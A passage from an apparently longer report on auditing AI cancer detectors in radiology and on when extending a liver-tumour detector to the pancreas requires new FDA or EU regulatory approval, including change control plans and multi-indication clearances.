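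A hospital with 12,000 scans a year would find about 32 cancers this way, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 15 percentage points. The hospital could then detect a collapse in sensitivity but not a gradual decline, so hospitals with the same detector should pool their results. The estimated sensitivity will also tend to be too high, because an alarm leads to further tests and a quicker diagnosis, while the audit doesn't count some missed cancers because they are diagnosed elsewhere or after it ends.

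The audit should also cover cancers outside the detector's scope. A hospital that still uses a liver-only detector can look for patients with pancreatic cancer whose earlier scans produced an empty mask. If the radiologist also missed a visible tumour, reviewers should ask whether the empty mask had falsely reassured the radiologist.

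## When a new organ needs new regulatory approval

In both the United States and the European Union, a detector used in patient care is a medical device, and its maker may sell it only for a stated purpose. Extending a liver detector to the pancreas changes that purpose, so the maker will almost always have to go back to the regulator, however well the retrained detector performs.

### Intended use and the 510(k) route

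In its 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a device's intended use as its general purpose or function. The indications for use are more specific and describe the disease or condition and the patients. A liver detector's intended use might be to help radiologists find suspected tumours on CT, and its indication might be liver tumours in adults who have a contrast scan of the abdomen.

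Most imaging AI reaches the US market through a premarket notification, called a 510(k). The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, its maker can ask the FDA to classify it through the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval.

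A new indication can require a new 510(k) without creating a new intended use. If the FDA accepts that finding pancreatic tumours serves the same general purpose as the predicate device, the maker can still use the 510(k) route. Otherwise, the maker needs a De Novo request or premarket approval, which usually requires more evidence and takes longer.

### Three changes to a liver detector

US regulations require a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". This includes changes that improve safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this rule into a series of questions.

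| Question about the software change | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity? | Record the change |
| Does it only restore the cleared specification? | Record the change |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | New 510(k) likely |
| Does it add or alter a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm? | New 510(k) likely |
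| Could it significantly affect clinical performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) likely |

If an update introduces a bug that stops a detector from subtracting the 1,024 offset from its Hounsfield values, fixing the bug restores the cleared specification, so the maker probably needs only to document the fix. Retraining, however, changes the network's weights and can change which tumours it finds.

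If the maker's risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, a new submission is required even if test results are good. The maker must also compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, rather than with the previous release. Three updates that each raise sensitivity by 2 percentage points therefore count as a 6-point change.

**Retraining on more liver scans** usually needs a new 510(k) unless the FDA has approved the change in advance. In one FDA example, a company improves a heart monitor's algorithm for detecting dangerous rhythms and must submit the change because it affects sensitivity and specificity. Retraining a liver detector to find more tumours is closely similar. The legal test is whether a change could have a significant effect, so it is not enough for a maker to argue that a minor retraining has none.

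Installing the same detector at a new hospital normally needs no submission, provided the scanners, scan types and patients match the labelling. The software has not changed, and the FDA regards moves between professionally supervised settings as less risky than a move from hospital to home. Accuracy may still fall at the new site, so the hospital needs its own test even though the regulator does not require one. If the maker changes the alarm threshold for that hospital, this alters the detector's performance, and the maker must assess it like any other change.

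Extending the detector to the pancreas almost certainly needs a new submission. The FDA lists a new disease, or a new anatomical site that implies a new disease, among the changes likely to require a 510(k), and pancreatic cancer is a new disease for a liver detector. A new body part does not always require a submission. For example, moving a system of bone plates and screws from one long bone to another may not need one, while moving it from a limb to the skull probably does.

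The choice between one network and two also affects how much the maker has to submit. If the maker trains the liver network to cover the pancreas as well, its liver results may change, and the maker must assess its performance on both organs. With separate networks, the cleared liver detector can stay as it is. The maker can also release minor liver fixes while the FDA reviews the pancreas submission, because the FDA lets changes that don't need clearance go ahead if they work independently of those that do.

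### Approving updates in advance

A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve certain future changes to a device when it approves the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that lists the changes, gives the methods for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). If an update follows the approved plan, the maker can release it without another submission.

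A plan for the liver detector might allow yearly retraining on new contrast scans. It could require each update to produce fewer false alarms than the cleared version, with sensitivity no more than 2 percentage points lower. The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the latest version, using data independent of the training data and generally from different sites. If an update fails and the maker can't fix the problem, the maker must record the failure and withhold the update.

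Plans can also cover new makes of scanner and adjustments for particular hospitals, but the maker has to follow the agreed methods. In an FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard to judge the results, so it needs a new submission. The maker of a tumour detector would also need one if the plan called for tissue diagnoses and the maker used radiologists' opinions instead.

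A new organ is very unlikely to fit within a predetermined change control plan. The law requires planned changes to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA says they should generally also stay within its indications for use, because most changes to indications are hard to assess in advance. It allows some exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device.

The closest example in the 2024 text involves software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its maker trains it on the same images to recognise a collapsed lung as well, and the new function matches the old one in sensitivity and specificity. The maker still needs a new submission, because the plan did not include this function. The FDA probably would not have accepted the function in the plan either, given the general rule on indications, though the example does not address this.

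The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three-part plan. The law sets the limit on intended use, so new guidance cannot remove it. A maker can ask the FDA for early feedback on an unusual plan, but it is more realistic to submit the pancreas function in full and attach a plan for retraining it later.

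### Clearances that cover several conditions

Even with general models, makers still test each condition separately, but they can now put many conditions into one submission. Aidoc, an Israeli medical AI company, received FDA clearance in January 2026 for software that flags urgent findings on body CT. According to Aidoc (2026), a single foundation model supports all 11 newly cleared indications. The review took 112 days, according to the dates in the FDA's database.

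The consultancy Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, lists 280 test cases for each indication but only 1,769 different scans in total. Many scans must have been used for more than one condition, because eleven separate sets would have needed 3,080. For pelvic fracture, Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* gives a sensitivity of 96.5 per cent and a specificity of 96.4 per cent. Both had to exceed 80 per cent, and the AUC had to exceed 0.95.

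Aidoc used a separate 510(k) for four other conditions, including a collapsed lung and shoulder fractures. The Innolitics entry describes the shoulder algorithm as fine-tuned from a foundation model and gives its results separately. Aidoc therefore still had to show that the product worked for shoulder fractures, even with a shared foundation model.

In November 2025, the FDA cleared the first product from A2z Radiology AI, a Boston company, for seven abdominal findings, which Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* lists. The 510k Database records that this clearance included an authorised change plan. Hall (2026) reports in *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* that the company still obtained another 510(k) in September 2026 for a product covering 10 findings, including appendicitis and kidney injury. The full plan is not public, but the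 second clearance suggests that it did not cover these conditions.

Approval depends on the disease as well as the organ. The first a2z product checks the pancreas for acute pancreatitis, but its indications do not include pancreatic cancer.

The Aidoc and a2z products do triage, moving urgent scans up the reading list. Marking a suspected tumour for a radiologist is a different function, called computer-aided detection. Products built on foundation models have been cleared for detection too, including the one described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). In November 2026, Qure.ai announced in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) that one decision covered detection and diagnosis for 10 findings related to lung nodules. Its software for measuring calcium in the heart's arteries, which can use the same chest scan, received a separate clearance.

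### The European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 governs a tumour detector as a device, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. Neither law uses the 510(k) comparison with a predicate.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker states an intended purpose, which covers roughly what the FDA divides between intended use and indications. Software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. If a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, the software is class IIb or III.

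For class III devices, the maker needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For devices in lower classes, the maker has to report planned substantial changes in its quality system or its range of devices. Retraining the liver detector may need review under these rules, whereas installing it unchanged at another hospital normally does not. Adding the pancreas changes the detector's intended purpose and requires new clinical evidence.

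Some older devices, approved under the previous EU directives, may stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, but only if their makers do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. Adding the pancreas to a liver-tumour detector in this group would end that permission, so the maker would first need certification under the current regulation.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Planned retraining on liver scans can therefore go ahead without a new assessment, much as it can under a US change plan. An unplanned extension to the pancreas requires one because it alters the intended purpose.

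As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applies its high-risk requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A maker planning a release for 2027 or 2028 should check the amended text for the current date. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

### Use outside the approved purpose

US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for a condition outside its indications, known as off-label use, but the maker may not promote the device for that condition. A doctor could therefore run a cleared liver detector on a patient with a suspected pancreatic tumour, but the cross-organ test gives no reason to expect a useful result.

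A hospital that retrains the detector no longer has the device the FDA cleared. The 510(k) requirement applies to those who put a device into commercial distribution, so it is less clear whether a hospital needs clearance for software it modifies only for its own patients. The need is much clearer if the hospital shares the software with other hospitals or sells it to them. A general model downloaded from a research group may have no clearance for any condition, in which case using it to guide care is not off-label use of an approved product. The hospital needs legal advice before relying on either kind of software, and a study also needs ethical review.

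Under EU rules, someone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market generally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. An exemption lets hospitals make or modify devices for their own use, but they need a suitable quality system and may not transfer the device to another organisation. They must also show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs, which would be harder once a certified pancreas detector was available.

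### Should each organ need its own approval?

The cross-organ test strongly supports requiring separate evidence for each condition. General models cover more conditions, but they also do well on some and badly on others, and an average over many conditions would hide the failures.

The main objection is the amount of testing required. HoloCT's training data covers 50 types of lesion, so testing each type on 280 cases would take 14,000 cases if no scan counted toward more than one type. Enough cases of rare diseases would also be hard to find. If half the 280 cases had to be pancreatic cancers, a hospital with the cancer rate in PANDA's first consecutive series would have to go through about 52,000 patients to find them. A change to the shared weights could also affect how well the model detects every condition, so the maker might have to repeat all the tests after each update.

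Aidoc's submission shows that makers can reduce this cost by reusing scans and submitting many conditions together. Regulators can accept a single submission and still require separate results for each condition. A change plan can then specify which tests the maker must repeat after retraining.

Testing conditions one at a time can also miss a problem with the product as a whole. Aidoc reports a mean specificity of 98 per cent across its 11 indications. If false alarms for different conditions were independent, the share of patients with none of these conditions who received at least one would be

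1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

About one such patient in five would trigger an alert, although the results for each condition alone would look very accurate. If the specificity for every condition were 80 per cent, the share would be 91 per cent. Real false alarms probably cluster in the same patients, which would lower both figures. A regulator should still ask for the combined rate, because it determines how many alerts radiologists must handle.

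Models that accept free text are the hardest to fit into this system, because users can ask the model to look for conditions that nobody has tested. Even for a tested condition, the results can depend on the wording of the request, as they did with HoloCT. To address this, a maker could offer a fixed list of requests and test each one exactly as the product will use it. The product would then have a definite set of indications, but users would lose much of the flexibility that makes a general model attractive.
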